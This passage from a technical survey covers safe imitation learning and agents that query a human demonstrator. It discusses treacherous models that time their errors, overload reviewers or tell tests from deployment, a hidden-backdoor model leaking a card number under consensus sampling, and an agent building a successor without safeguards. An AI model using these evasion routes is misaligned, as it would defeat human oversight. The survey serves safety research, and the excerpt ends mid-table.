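A large total weight does not always mean many queries. As Cohen noted, one treacherous model with a thousand times the true model's weight causes only one query, because the answer eliminates it. The number of queries becomes large when many models err at different times. Christiano thought there would be many such models. If a treacherous model is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, adding 100 arbitrary bits gives about $2^{100}$ variants that are at most as long as the honest one.

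Cohen expected many hostile models to err at the same few moments, when the stakes are highest. If a thousand models make the same false prediction about one large transfer, one query to the employee eliminates them all. Spreading out their errors would require more queries and use up the employee's time, but a model that errs early to do this is eliminated and gains nothing.

Christiano replied that the assistant is almost certain to query at a moment that many treacherous models choose, so a capable model would pick a moment when a query is less likely. He argued that if a company will answer only a billion queries and faces a billion capable treacherous models, it should expect to lose at least as much as it would from the billionth-best opportunity for treachery.

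Cohen answered that his imitator is never unguarded as long as its caution parameter, α, is low enough to keep the true model in the top set. A query becomes likely whenever a treacherous model in that set predicts something that the true model rules out. Christiano's argument therefore applies to a company that limits its queries in advance. A company that answers every query stays protected, but may have to answer impractically many.

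Evan Hubinger, who introduced the term "inner alignment" for this kind of problem, suggested that treacherous models might all behave well until the true model had dropped out of the top set, and then all err at once. Waiting does not by itself push the true model out, because a model that makes the same predictions as the true one gains no weight relative to it. Cohen's theorem also limits the chance that the true model ever drops out.

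That limit is useful only if α is small enough. Another commenter, Koen Holtman, considered $10^{10}$ equally weighted candidates with α at $10^{-4}$. The top set then holds 10,000 of them, so the true model has one chance in a million of being included. If all 10,000 predict the same action, and that action kills the demonstrator, the imitator takes it without asking. Later queries get no response, and the imitator gradually gives more weight to models that predict no response. Holtman remarked that the imitator would then fit a demonstrator who had always intended to be killed. With α below $10^{-10}$, the top set includes every candidate, and the true model's different prediction prevents the killing.

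### When many assistants stop at once

Kosoy's analysis also assumed that a query can never turn safe behaviour into unsafe behaviour, an assumption she said people should question. Christiano asked what would happen if all the aligned systems stopped to ask at the same time.

Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 messages a day and normally passes 40 of them to an employee who can answer 200. If a bank changes the format of its payment notices and the candidate models disagree about the new ones, the employee might face all 1,000. One company could cope by borrowing staff from another, but not if every company uses the same assistant. A treacherous model could cause this overload deliberately, because it can force a query to the employee even when it can't force a bad action.

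Kosoy suggested starting with a single AI project that would research how to organise the world, instead of putting trillions of robots under this kind of oversight. This would avoid the problem for a laboratory planning its first powerful system, but would not help companies that already depend on such assistants.

### Gradient descent and Bayesian updating

These algorithms keep a weight for every candidate, whereas developers usually train a neural network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a single model. Hubinger initially thought Cohen had assumed the problem away by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian. Shah replied that the Bayesian updating represents the process that selects models. That process could select a treacherous model, and the algorithm limits the chance of harm if it does. Hubinger accepted this but still thought most of the danger came from the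 ways gradient descent differs from Bayesian updating.

Kosoy regarded the poor mathematical understanding of neural networks as a separate problem. She expected any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian reasoning, meaning that it would provably need few examples relative to some rich prior. Hubinger doubted that this would be enough, because the veto rule needs several rival models and gradient descent finds only one. Training from different random starting points would produce more, but he cited evidence that the resulting networks behave very similarly, and more so as they get larger.

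Kosoy then proposed training a network to recognise when to ask. Developers would generate artificial worlds at random, with simpler worlds more likely, and have the network make predictions in them. The reward would be zero for asking, positive for an accurate prediction and negative for giving some outcome far too high a probability. They would then test the network in new artificial worlds. If it made no dangerous error in a million trials, each as long as the planned deployment, they could be 95% confident that its chance of making one in a further trial was below about three in a million.

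Hubinger objected that a capable network could learn to tell trials from the real world and behave well only in trials. It could learn the date from internet text, for example, or whether anyone had yet factored a well-known challenge number. Kosoy answered that this would be impossible if the real world were a typical draw from the same distribution as the artificial worlds. Hubinger agreed that the difficulty was this form of realizability, but seriously doubted that it would hold in practice. An inbox full of real customers' letters would probably look quite unlike a randomly generated world.

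### Consensus sampling

Consensus sampling, the algorithm from Kalai and colleagues that needs at least $m$ of $k$ generative models to be safe, avoids the question of priors. A short calculation shows why it limits risk. Let $p_i(y)$ be the probability that model $i$ gives to an output $y$. In a single attempt, the chance of producing $y$ is the chance of drawing it from a randomly chosen model times the chance of accepting it:

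$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k p_i(y)\;\times\;\frac{\text{mean of the } m \text{ lowest } p_i(y)}{\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k p_i(y)}\;=\;\text{mean of the } m \text{ lowest } p_i(y).$$

This is no more than the average for any particular $m$ models, including the $m$ safest. Summing over all unsafe outputs, and over the $R$ attempts allowed before the algorithm abstains, shows that the algorithm's risk is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $m$ safest models. Suppose two of three models would each produce a harmful reply once in a million times. With ten attempts, the combination produces one at most once in 100,000 times, even if the third model would produce only harmful replies.

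The chance of abstaining depends on how much the safe models overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the lower of their two probabilities. If two safe models out of three overlap by 0.2, the algorithm abstains after $R$ attempts with probability at most $0.9^R$. Reducing this limit to 1% takes 44 attempts, which also raises the limit on risk to 44 times that of the safe models. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method can improve on both the worst-case risk and the abstention rate.

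The guarantee against frequent abstention also requires a majority of the models to be safe. If only one is known to be safe, as in Christiano's example, the limit on risk still holds, but a hostile model can make the algorithm abstain every time. Because the algorithm relies on agreement, it tends to reject an excellent answer that only one model would give, even when all the models are safe. Kalai and colleagues defend this by citing a random number generator that a US agency adopted as a standard. It seemed the best design available, but years later it turned out to contain a deliberate backdoor.

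One experiment combined three image sources, one of which hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would give an unsafe picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no unsafe pictures in 30 prompts, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one attempt to zero with four. But the test was easy because the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the hostile source put all its probability on a single picture that the other two were very unlikely to produce.

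The method also limits a hostile model to revealing $\log_2(R+1)$ bits per answer. With $R = 44$ attempts, that is about 5.5 bits. The card number takes 67 bits, so a hostile model could still reveal all of it over 13 answers.

The assumption that enough models are safe is hardest to justify when the models have a common origin. Suppose each of three models has a 10% chance of being unsafe. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least two are unsafe is 2.8%. If all three share the same flaw or none does, it is 10%. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that shared weights, data and training may make the outputs of AI systems more correlated than those of people.

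*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by recording acceptance probabilities after failed attempts and using them to exclude models that seem unsafe for a particular task. It proves that the extended method can keep risk below a controllable threshold. However, if a model behaves well until one critical request, the record will contain little reason to exclude it before then.

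### Copying a bad employee

The guarantees for imitators measure safety relative to the demonstrator, so none of them protects a company from the demonstrator's own faults. Suppose the employee diverts 1% of refunds to a friend. An assistant with no regret relative to the employee does the same. If the employee handled 200 refunds a day, he diverted two of them, but an assistant that handles 20,000 will divert 200.

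The same is true of the Bayesian imitator's bound on bad events. The bound starts from the probability that the employee would cause the event, so if that is 1%, the bound cannot be lower than 1%. Queries do not help either, because the employee answers them. One commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* doubted plans to build powerful systems out of many imitated people, arguing that people themselves are not safe enough.

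A learner can do better than the demonstrator only if something distinguishes the bad decisions from the good ones. Sriraman and colleagues prove that without some such assumption, the intended decisions may be impossible to identify from the observed ones. Their algorithm for unknown slips relies on how common each decision is. Let $q$ be the chance of a slip, and let $\rho$ be the largest share of slips that can go to any one wrong decision. The right decision then appears with probability at least $1-q$, and each wrong one through slips with probability at most $q\rho$. The right decision is the most common if

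$$q(1+\rho)<1.$$

The algorithm can tolerate a slip rate of just under 50% if every slip leads to the same wrong decision, and almost 91% if slips spread evenly over ten wrong decisions. It needs much more data as the slip rate nears the limit. With one wrong alternative and a slip rate of 40%, the guarantee requires 25 times as many episodes as it would without slips.

An employee who always overpays one friend is not slipping in this sense, so the learner copies the overpayments.

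### When a minority of the records is corrupt

A company may have records from many employees, most of whom are honest. In *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022), an adversary can replace any fixed share $c < 1/2$ of the recorded decisions with anything. The learner gets no further access to the demonstrator.

Ordinary behaviour cloning chooses the model with the lowest average loss on the records, and a few extreme records can distort an average. Liu and colleagues use medians instead:

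1. Divide the records at random into batches of at most $1/(3c)$ records each.
2. For any two candidates, calculate the difference between their average losses in each batch.
3. Compare the two candidates by the median of these differences.
4. Choose the candidate that does best against its strongest rival.

If 10% of 60,000 records are corrupt and the records are split into 20,000 batches of three, the 6,000 corrupt records can spoil at most 6,000 batches, or 30%. Since most batches are clean, the median of the batch values must lie within the range of the clean batches' values, however extreme the corrupt records are.

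For a finite class that contains the honest demonstrator's policy, the group bounds the average squared distance between this policy and the learned one. As the number of records grows, part of the bound falls to zero at the same rate as for cloning on clean data. The rest includes a term of order $c$, which more data cannot reduce. At 10% corruption, and ignoring constants, this term alone allows a distance of $\sqrt{0.1}$, which means the learned policy could make a different decision about 32% of the time.

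The guarantee for total reward is even weaker, because it multiplies this distance by the square of the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of steps that matter. If the horizon is 100 steps and each step is worth at most 1, the bound guarantees nothing unless fewer than about one record in 10,000 is corrupt.

The method performed far better in experiments than these bounds suggest. On four simulated robots, with up to 20% of the recorded actions corrupted, it did almost as well as cloning from clean records, while ordinary cloning failed badly and did not recover with more data. But the corrupted actions were either random or at the extremes of the allowed range, and the group chose at random which records to corrupt. They also used a gradient-based approximation, because the procedure the theorem covers is too hard to optimise exactly.

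An adversary who chooses which records to corrupt can do much more harm with the same share. If transfers from the company's main account make up 0.5% of the archive, someone who can rewrite 1% of the archive can rewrite every record of those transfers. No method could then learn from those records how an honest employee handles such transfers. A small corrupt share may therefore be enough to cause a catastrophe, even though it matters little for the average refund.

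### When honest records are the minority

Suppose only a quarter of an archive of 10,000 decisions is honest, and the rest comes equally from three employees who each follow a different dishonest rule. All four rules fit the same number of records, so no algorithm can tell from the archive which rule is honest. The same problem can arise even when half the records are honest, because the other half can all follow a single dishonest rule.

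*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies what a learner can still achieve in this position. In list-decodable learning, which others had introduced earlier, the learner returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. In the archive example, it would return all four rules.

One crude way to make such a list is to guess which records are honest. If three honest records are enough to identify the honest rule, a random set of three is all honest one time in 64, so 300 random sets will almost certainly include one. Charikar and colleagues have a more efficient method for a broad group of estimation problems. It works because dishonest records similar to the honest ones can't change the answer much, while very different ones form clusters that the algorithm can separate.

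For example, the task may be to estimate the average of honest data whose standard deviation is at most σ in every direction. If a fraction $\alpha \le 1/2$ of the data is honest, the best answer on the list is off by about $\sigma/\sqrt\alpha$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is $2\sigma$ when a quarter of the data is honest and $10\sigma$ when 1% is.

To choose from the list, the company needs some records that it knows are honest. Charikar and colleagues use the term semi-verified learning for learning from a large untrusted archive and a small checked sample. They expect about $\log m$ checked records to be enough for a list of $m$ answers. Suppose each wrong rule disagrees with the honest one on 20% of requests, and a trusted manager decides some requests chosen at random. To rule out every wrong rule with 95% confidence, the manager has to decide 19 requests if the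 list has four rules and 35 if it has a hundred.

*A Data Prism* (2017) applies semi-verified learning to crowds of workers. Each worker answers some of $n$ yes-or-no questions, and only a small share of the workers is reliable. The number of answers someone has to verify depends on that share and on the accuracy required, but it does not grow with $n$. Given enough workers, a manager might therefore need to check no more answers for a million questions than for a thousand.

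Early lists were short but inaccurate. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed that a longer list can make the best answer as accurate as desired. They assume that the honest data follow a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. To get within a distance $r$ of the true average, the list needs about

$$L=\exp\!\left(\frac{\ln^2(1/\alpha)}{r^2}\right)$$

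answers, with an unknown constant in the exponent, and they prove that no method can do substantially better. The length does not depend on $d$, the number of quantities in each record.

If a quarter of the data is honest and that constant is 1, the list has about 2,200 answers for $r=0.5$ and about $10^{83}$ for $r=0.1$. The number of verified records needed grows only as $\ln L/r^2$, which is about 31 for $r=0.5$ and 19,000 for $r=0.1$. If each record has a million quantities, estimating the average to within 0.1 from verified records alone would take about 100 million. But the algorithm's running time includes $d$ raised to a power that grows with $\ln L$, which is 192 for $r=0.1$, so the more accurate version is far beyond what any computer could run.

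Random checks are a poor way to find a rule that is dishonest only in rare cases. If a rule differs from the honest one on one request in 10,000, the manager would have to decide roughly 30,000 random requests to have a 95% chance of seeing one where they differ. A better method is to run KWIK learning's enumeration algorithm on the list, with the manager as the demonstrator. With four rules, it would query the manager at most three times. But this works only if one of the rules is exactly honest, and list-decodable learning guarantees only that one is close to honest.

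## Asking for help when one error is irreparable

Suppose the email assistant can also approve transfers from the company's main account, and one wrong approval could bankrupt the company. The stakes are no longer low, and an ordinary regret bound is too weak, because the average error can go to zero while bankruptcy becomes almost certain. If the assistant adds a 1% chance of bankruptcy to each of 10,000 decisions, its regret, counted in expected bankruptcies, is 100. This equals $\sqrt T$, which is normally a good rate, but the company's chance of surviving all 10,000 decisions is $0.99^{10{,}000}$, or about $2\times10^{-44}$. Over a million decisions, regret of $\sqrt T$ would mean an added risk of only 0.1% per decision, but the chance of survival would fall to about $e^{-1000}$.

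### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut and colleagues therefore define the payoff of a decision as the chance of getting through that round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through every round is the product of the payoffs. If $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the payoff of decision $y_t$ on input $x_t$, and $\pi$ is the demonstrator's policy, the regret is

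$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

If the employee would get through a million transfers with probability 99.9% and the assistant with probability 98.9%, the regret is 0.01. Plaut and colleagues require the expected regret, not just its average per round, to go to zero as $T$ grows.

Total risk is lower for deployments with a longer planned length $T$, though it cannot shrink over time within a single deployment. The developers choose the algorithm's settings to suit $T$, so an assistant that will handle a million transfers asks more questions in total, and takes less risk per transfer, than one that will handle ten thousand. The number of queries must still be sublinear in $T$, so that the share of transfers the employee has to decide goes to zero.

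The imitator never sees the payoffs and can learn only what the employee would decide. If a transfer carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of bankruptcy and nothing goes wrong, nobody finds out what the risk was.

### Local generalization

An answer about one transfer is useful only if it carries over to similar ones. Plaut and colleagues treat inputs as points in an $n$-dimensional space and assume that, for some number $L$,

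$$|\mu_t(x,\pi(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi(x'))|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

When $x$ arrives, copying what the employee decided for a nearby $x'$ must be almost as safe as doing what the employee would decide for $x$. This assumption is called local generalization. The employee's decisions can still change abruptly. If the employee approves transfers of up to 5,000 euros and refuses larger ones, the assumption only requires that approving and refusing transfers near 5,000 euros be about equally safe.

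Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on how one measures similarity. Transfers to a supplier and to a thief may have account numbers that differ by a single digit. A suitable representation of the inputs would put these two transfers far apart. The algorithm doesn't need to know $L$ or the representation, but it needs to know how far each new input is from earlier ones.

Some assumption of this kind is necessary. Without one, every departure from the employee's decisions could be fatal, so the imitator would have to make no mistakes. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general with a sublinear number of queries, even if the inputs are smooth and the class has finite VC dimension. For example, if the employee's rule approves only amounts within a narrow band, the imitator has to ask about nearly every new amount until one falls in the band.

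### Too few questions to cover the ground

Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any algorithm with sublinear queries, the worst-case expected regret tends to 1. In the worst case, then, the imitator is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the demonstrator would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the inputs are independent random numbers between 0 and 1 and the imitator knows all of them in advance.

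The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into equal sections. In each section, a coin toss determines whether approving or refusing is safe, and the employee always knows which one is safe. The safe decision carries no risk. The risk of the other decision is zero at the edges of the section and rises with slope $L$ to a peak in the middle. Because both decisions are safe at the edges, neighbouring sections can have different safe decisions without violating local generalization. The employee's answer in one section doesn't help to identify the safe decision in any other.

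With a million transfers, 10,000 sections, $L=1$ and 1,000 queries, at least 9,000 sections never get a query, and the imitator is wrong about half the time in those sections. A wrong decision carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the imitator makes about 450,000 of them, so the chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

The number of sections has to be well above the number of queries, or the imitator could ask once in each. It also has to be well below the number of transfers. With a million sections, each mistake would carry so little risk that even an imitator that was always wrong would have about a 78% chance of surviving.

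In this construction the employee may follow any of $2^{10{,}000}$ rules, and the number of possible rules grows with $T$. Plaut and colleagues assume, for their positive result, that the employee's rule belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. Either the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or it has finite VC dimension and the inputs are smooth.

### Hedge, with a check for unfamiliar inputs

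Their algorithm first replaces the class with a finite list of candidates that approximates it. It then combines Hedge with a test of whether the present input is familiar:

1. On a random share of rounds, query the employee and use the answer to update the candidates' weights.
2. On the other rounds, draw a candidate according to the weights and take its decision as a proposal.
3. Before acting on any proposal, search the stored inputs for ones on which the employee made the same decision. If none is within a distance $r$ of the present input, query the employee, follow the answer and store it.
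4. If there is one, carry out the proposal.

The search ignores inputs on which the employee decided differently. If the assistant proposes to approve a transfer, a hundred similar transfers that the employee refused do not support that proposal.

Hedge limits the number of wrong proposals, and the search limits the risk each one can add. If the assistant wrongly approves $x$, the employee must have approved a stored transfer within distance $r$ of $x$. By local generalization, approving $x$ adds at most $Lr$ to the risk, so the total added risk is at most $Lr$ times the number of mistakes. A smaller $r$ reduces the risk each mistake can add, but the imitator then needs more queries before every new input has a close neighbour.

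With the settings that Plaut and colleagues choose, the bounds grow with $T$ as

$$\text{regret}\sim T^{-1/(2n+1)}\ln T,\qquad \text{queries}\sim T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)} .$$

These expressions omit constants and factors for $L$, the complexity of the class, and the smoothness and spread of the inputs. With all of these set to 1 and a million transfers, one input dimension gives a regret bound of about 0.14 and about 100,000 queries. Ten dimensions give a bound of about 7 and about 720,000 queries. That bound is vacuous because a probability cannot exceed 1. It drops below 1 only for deployments of more than about $10^{41}$ transfers, and an email takes far more than ten numbers to describe.

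Even a regret of 0.14 may be too low. Plaut and colleagues derive it from a more general bound with another logarithmic factor, which is about 9 here and would raise the regret to 1.3. Their query bound also has a factor of $\ln T$, but in the general version the logarithms affect only a minor term, and the total is about 120,000 queries.

### Three reductions, and an assistant that also has work to do

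An assistant that refused every transfer might never bankrupt the company, but it would be useless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to learners that must also earn rewards. In this setting, decisions affect what happens next, and the environment never resets.

The "Heaven or Hell" problem illustrates the difficulty. One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell), and the learner can't tell which is which. Under the standard definition, a learner that ends up in Hell has almost no regret, because all actions there are equally good. The new definition compares the total rewards the employee and the assistant earn when run separately from the same starting point, so any angry letters the assistant provokes also count against it.

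The proof uses three reductions, each of which turns a guarantee for one problem into a guarantee for a harder one. The first deals with missing feedback. For example, the halving algorithm with 1,024 candidates makes at most ten mistakes when it is told the right answer every time. If the employee instead audits a random tenth of a million transfers, and the algorithm updates only on those, it makes at most ten mistakes on audited transfers. Each mistake has a one-in-ten chance of being audited, so the expected total is at most 100.

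The second reduction adds the check for unfamiliar inputs. If $L=1$, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and $r$ is 0.0001, then 100 mistakes add at most $100\times0.0001=0.01$ to the total risk. Covering the interval takes about 10,000 stored inputs for each of the two decisions, so the employee answers about 120,000 questions, including the audits. This 1% limit has no hidden constants and holds for any sequence of transfers, but it depends heavily on the inputs being one-dimensional. With two dimensions, covering the space at the same $r$ could take 200 million stored inputs, far more than the number of transfers.

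The third reduction extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning rewards, without changing the algorithm. Because the imitator never observes payoffs, its decisions satisfy the bound for every payoff function that obeys local generalization, including one chosen afterwards. The proof uses payoffs that represent the chance of moving into one set of situations rather than another. If the bound is small for all of these, the assistant reaches nearly the same situations as the employee would, with nearly the same probabilities. Reaching a different situation reduces the reward by at most one unit in each remaining round, so the shortfall in total reward is at most $T+1$ times the bound on catastrophe. If the bound is 0.01 and the maximum total reward is a million, the assistant earns at most about 10,000 less than the employee.

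The final theorem covers infinite classes and any number of dimensions, with settings that query less often. Its bounds are

$$\text{regret}\sim T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}\ln T,\qquad \text{queries}\sim T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)} .$$

Ignoring constants, a million rounds in one dimension give about 32,000 queries and a reward shortfall of up to 437,000. In ten dimensions, the queries rise to about 534,000, and the bound on the shortfall exceeds the total reward available. The theorem's value is in showing that a learner can, in principle, match a demonstrator and gradually stop asking for help, even in an unfamiliar environment with infinitely many situations, where an error can be irreparable.

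Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Constructing the finite list of candidates takes a lot of computation. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of distance, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and no such detector exists. If the detector rates a forged invoice as similar to a real one, the assistant pays the forged invoice without asking. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with an archive of past decisions could improve the bounds considerably, because the imitator would not have to cover the whole input space with queries.

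### Agents that can outdo the demonstrator

Earlier work used Bayesian reasoning instead of distances and focused on agents that pursue rewards directly. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), the danger is a trap, a situation that permanently lowers the rewards an agent can earn. The demonstrator must be "sane", meaning that they never take an action that leads into a trap and that in every situation they have at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action.

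The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the demonstrator. It works as follows:

1. Draw a hypothesis at random according to current beliefs, and follow the policy that would be best if it were true for a fixed number of rounds.
2. Before each action, check whether every surviving hypothesis gives the demonstrator some chance of taking it in this situation. If so, take the action. If not, let the demonstrator act.
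3. Update the beliefs, and discard any hypothesis whose probability has become very low.

Kosoy's agent treats an action as safe if the demonstrator might take it, and uses rewards to judge how good the action is. Suppose the demonstrator is an employee who picks one of five honest suppliers at random and never picks a fraudulent one. An imitator would also pick among the five at random, but Kosoy's agent learns which is best and settles on it, without ever trying a fraudulent supplier.

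The demonstrator's workload grows slowly, so an agent that plans over a period 10,000 times as long needs only about ten times as many answers. The bound on regret is much less useful. In an example with ten hypotheses and five actions, the demonstrator takes the best action at least 5% of the time, and each recoverable error loses about five rounds' reward. Even with the unknown constant set to 1, the agent has to plan over about 3.5 trillion rounds before the bound on its average loss falls to 10% of the maximum reward. The proof also requires that the agent is always in one of finitely many situations and that the list of hypotheses includes the truth.

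Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allowed infinitely many hypotheses and an environment that can depend on the whole past. Their agent keeps its most probable models of the world, enough to cover a share β of the posterior weight, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among those models. It lets the demonstrator act if every policy has a worst case of zero reward, or if the demonstrator would do much better according to a randomly drawn pair of models, one of the world and one of the demonstrator.

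The safety argument works by imagining a twin for the true model of the world. Let $E$ be an event that has never happened, such as the company's account reaching zero. The twin makes the same predictions as the true model until $E$ happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as $E$ has not happened, the evidence can't distinguish the two, so the twin keeps a fixed fraction $c_E$ of the true model's weight. If β is close enough to 1, the twin is always among the models the agent considers, and causing $E$ has a worst case of zero. The agent then does something else or asks. The probability that it ever causes $E$ before the demonstrator has done so is at most

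$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w},$$

where $w$ is the prior weight of the true model. If $c_E$ and $w$ are both 1/1,000, a limit of 1% requires $1-\beta=10^{-8}$. Nobody has to describe $E$ or recognise it as dangerous. It only has to be an event that some program could detect within set limits on time and memory.

The agent can't distinguish good novelties from bad ones, so it is just as reluctant to do something good for the first time, such as winning a customer in a new country. It can still outperform the demonstrator. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a demonstrator who tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which earns twice as much as the other. However pessimistic the agent is, it takes the better action more than half the time in the long run. They prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the demonstrator and that its chance of asking for help goes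 to zero, but they don't prove how soon. The method is also intractable for rich classes of models.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) obtains a regret rate with a simpler design. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward as low as $-L$, where $L$ here is a large number the developers choose. After a long run of good rewards, the agent believes it could gain little and lose a lot by trying anything new. If the value it expects falls to −1 or below, a demonstrator takes over. Demonstrators also take over at random, less and less often, so the agent can learn from them. The agent's regret against the best of several demonstrators grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$.

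If $L$ is large enough, the agent is certain not to cause any event that a short program can detect until a demonstrator has caused it. But $L$ has to double for every extra bit in the program, and the bound on how often the agent hands over control for safety grows in proportion to $L$. If the program takes 50 bits, $L$ must be at least $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, times an unknown constant. If the environment also takes 1,000 bits to describe and the agent looks about 100 steps ahead, the bound allows roughly $8\times10^{19}$ handovers.

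The random handovers also require a lot of the demonstrators' time. With the theorem's schedule and the same 100-step outlook, demonstrators would still be in control about 70% of the time after a million steps. The agent is not computable, so any real version would be an approximation.

### When the demonstrator is slow, absent or unsafe

All of these methods assume that the demonstrator can act before it is too late. An assistant can hold a transfer until the afternoon, but a self-driving car approaching a junction can't wait that long. In the scheme with audits, only the questions about unfamiliar inputs are urgent. The learner doesn't use an audit's answer for the decision being audited, so a late answer slows learning but doesn't make that decision more dangerous. But the urgent questions may come all at once, because the theorem limits their total and not how many arrive in a day.

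In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study a system that has nobody to ask for help. It can follow an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but may lose any amount, or abstain, which always earns 0. It sees a reward only when it acts, so it learns nothing by abstaining. They assume that the policy does well on a typical input, that rewards change gradually with distance from that input, and that inputs are independent draws from one distribution.

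The algorithm abstains on every input more than $\ln T$ from the typical one. It divides the remaining region into small cubes and follows the policy in each cube until the results show that doing so is harmful. If rewards fall by at most 1 per unit of distance, the worst single loss within that region is about 14 when $T$ is a million. A loss of that size is bad but tolerable, and the system learns from it. A system that always acts on its first input can have infinite expected regret if extreme inputs are common enough.

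The regret is sublinear for any fixed distribution, but in one dimension the bound is worse than the bound for always abstaining until $T$ reaches about 24 million, even with constants omitted. Liaw and Plaut also prove that if every input is far from the typical one, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, because the only way to find out whether acting is safe is to risk disaster. The method also requires abstaining to be harmless, which is usually true of holding back a suspicious transfer but may not be true of holding back the payroll.

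An unsafe demonstrator undermines every guarantee that depends on the demonstrator. Suppose the employee has a one-in-100,000 chance of bankrupting the company with each transfer. If the employee made a million transfers alone, the company would have about a one-in-22,000 chance of surviving. An assistant with a regret of 0.01 could then be certain to bankrupt it. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no demonstrator who is almost always safe.

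Agents that pursue rewards can also magnify a demonstrator's rare mistakes. Kosoy's agent considers an action safe if the demonstrator has any chance of taking it. If an employee has a one-in-a-million chance of approving a ruinous transfer, the agent may approve it without asking whenever it follows a mistaken hypothesis that predicts a profit. Her theorem assumes the employee has no chance of making such a mistake, but real employees can make them. The Bayesian imitator that acts only when its top models agree is less vulnerable to this problem. As long as the true model is among those top models, the imitator is at most twice as likely as the employee to make any given decision.

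Cohen and Hutter's theorem protects only against the first occurrence of an event. Once the employee has emptied the account, even for a good reason such as moving to another bank, the agent has a precedent for doing so. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent can tolerate some slips if $L$ is larger than necessary. If $L$ is a thousand times the minimum for an event, the agent leaves the first 36 occurrences to the demonstrators. Adding demonstrators raises the standard the agent's performance has to meet, but also adds people who could set a dangerous precedent.

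Ebtekar and Cohen point out that demonstrators also inherit the consequences of what others did before them. An employee who would never pay a stranger may do so after taking over from an assistant that has already changed the supplier's bank details. The agent might even build a successor without its safeguards, and a demonstrator who then takes over from the agent may be unable to stop the successor.

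## Robots that hand decisions to a person

A robot that learns by imitation needs a rule for when to hand control to the demonstrator. The rules engineers have tried are much simpler than the algorithms with proven guarantees.

### Predicted error, disagreement and risk

The original DAgger queries the demonstrator about every situation the imitator reaches. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger, which makes fewer queries. It trains a second network to predict, without querying the demonstrator, whether the imitator's steering will differ from the demonstrator's by more than a fixed threshold. When the network predicts that it will, the demonstrator drives, and only those moments go into the new training data.

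Zhang and Cho tested SafeDAgger in a racing simulator. The demonstrator was a program that knew the position of every car, while the imitator saw only camera images. After ordinary behaviour cloning, the car drove perfectly on the test tracks as long as the program took over whenever the rule required it. The program took over 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic. After three more rounds of training, the imitator drove perfectly without the program's help. Those rounds used 70,000 newly labelled images, whereas the original DAgger collected up to 390,000 in each round.

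SafeDAgger keeps much of DAgger's theoretical guarantee if the threshold gradually rises until the demonstrator never takes over. Zhang and Cho used a fixed threshold, so no theorem covers the version they ran.

A fixed threshold also treats all errors of the same size alike, although a small steering error is harmless on an open road and dangerous beside a wall. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) therefore trains several networks on the same demonstrations and uses their disagreement as a sign of danger. The robot acts only if the networks nearly agree and their average action is close to the demonstrator's.

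In their experiments, the demonstrators were again programs. In one experiment, the task was to balance a pendulum, and the group repeated six rounds of training 30 times. A rule that checked only for disagreement had no failures, while two rules that checked only for closeness to the demonstrator each had some failures. Thirty repetitions without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10% per repetition. With a simulated running robot, the disagreement rule also produced better imitators for the same loss of performance during training.

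EnsembleDAgger has no safety theorem either. It assumes that demonstrators keep away from danger, and that familiar situations are therefore safe. Menda and colleagues point out that this assumption fails at bottlenecks, where the task requires going close to danger.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) adds an estimate of risk for such cases. Another network learns to predict the robot's chance of completing the task from its current situation. The robot calls a person if the other networks disagree too much or if this chance is too low. The user sets a budget, such as 1% of time steps, and the software sets each threshold so that it alone would trigger a call in 1% of the situations visited so far. With two thresholds, the total number of calls can be about twice the budget. In one experiment, disagreement triggered a handover on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%.

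In that experiment, a simulated robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg, with a person at a keyboard as the demonstrator. Hoque and colleagues also tested LazyDAgger, a variant of SafeDAgger with longer handovers, and HG-DAgger, in which a person watches constantly and decides when to step in. The handover counts are averages over successful episodes:

| Method | Handovers per episode in training | Success alone | Handovers per episode after training | Success with help |
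|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | none | 24/100 | none | not tested |
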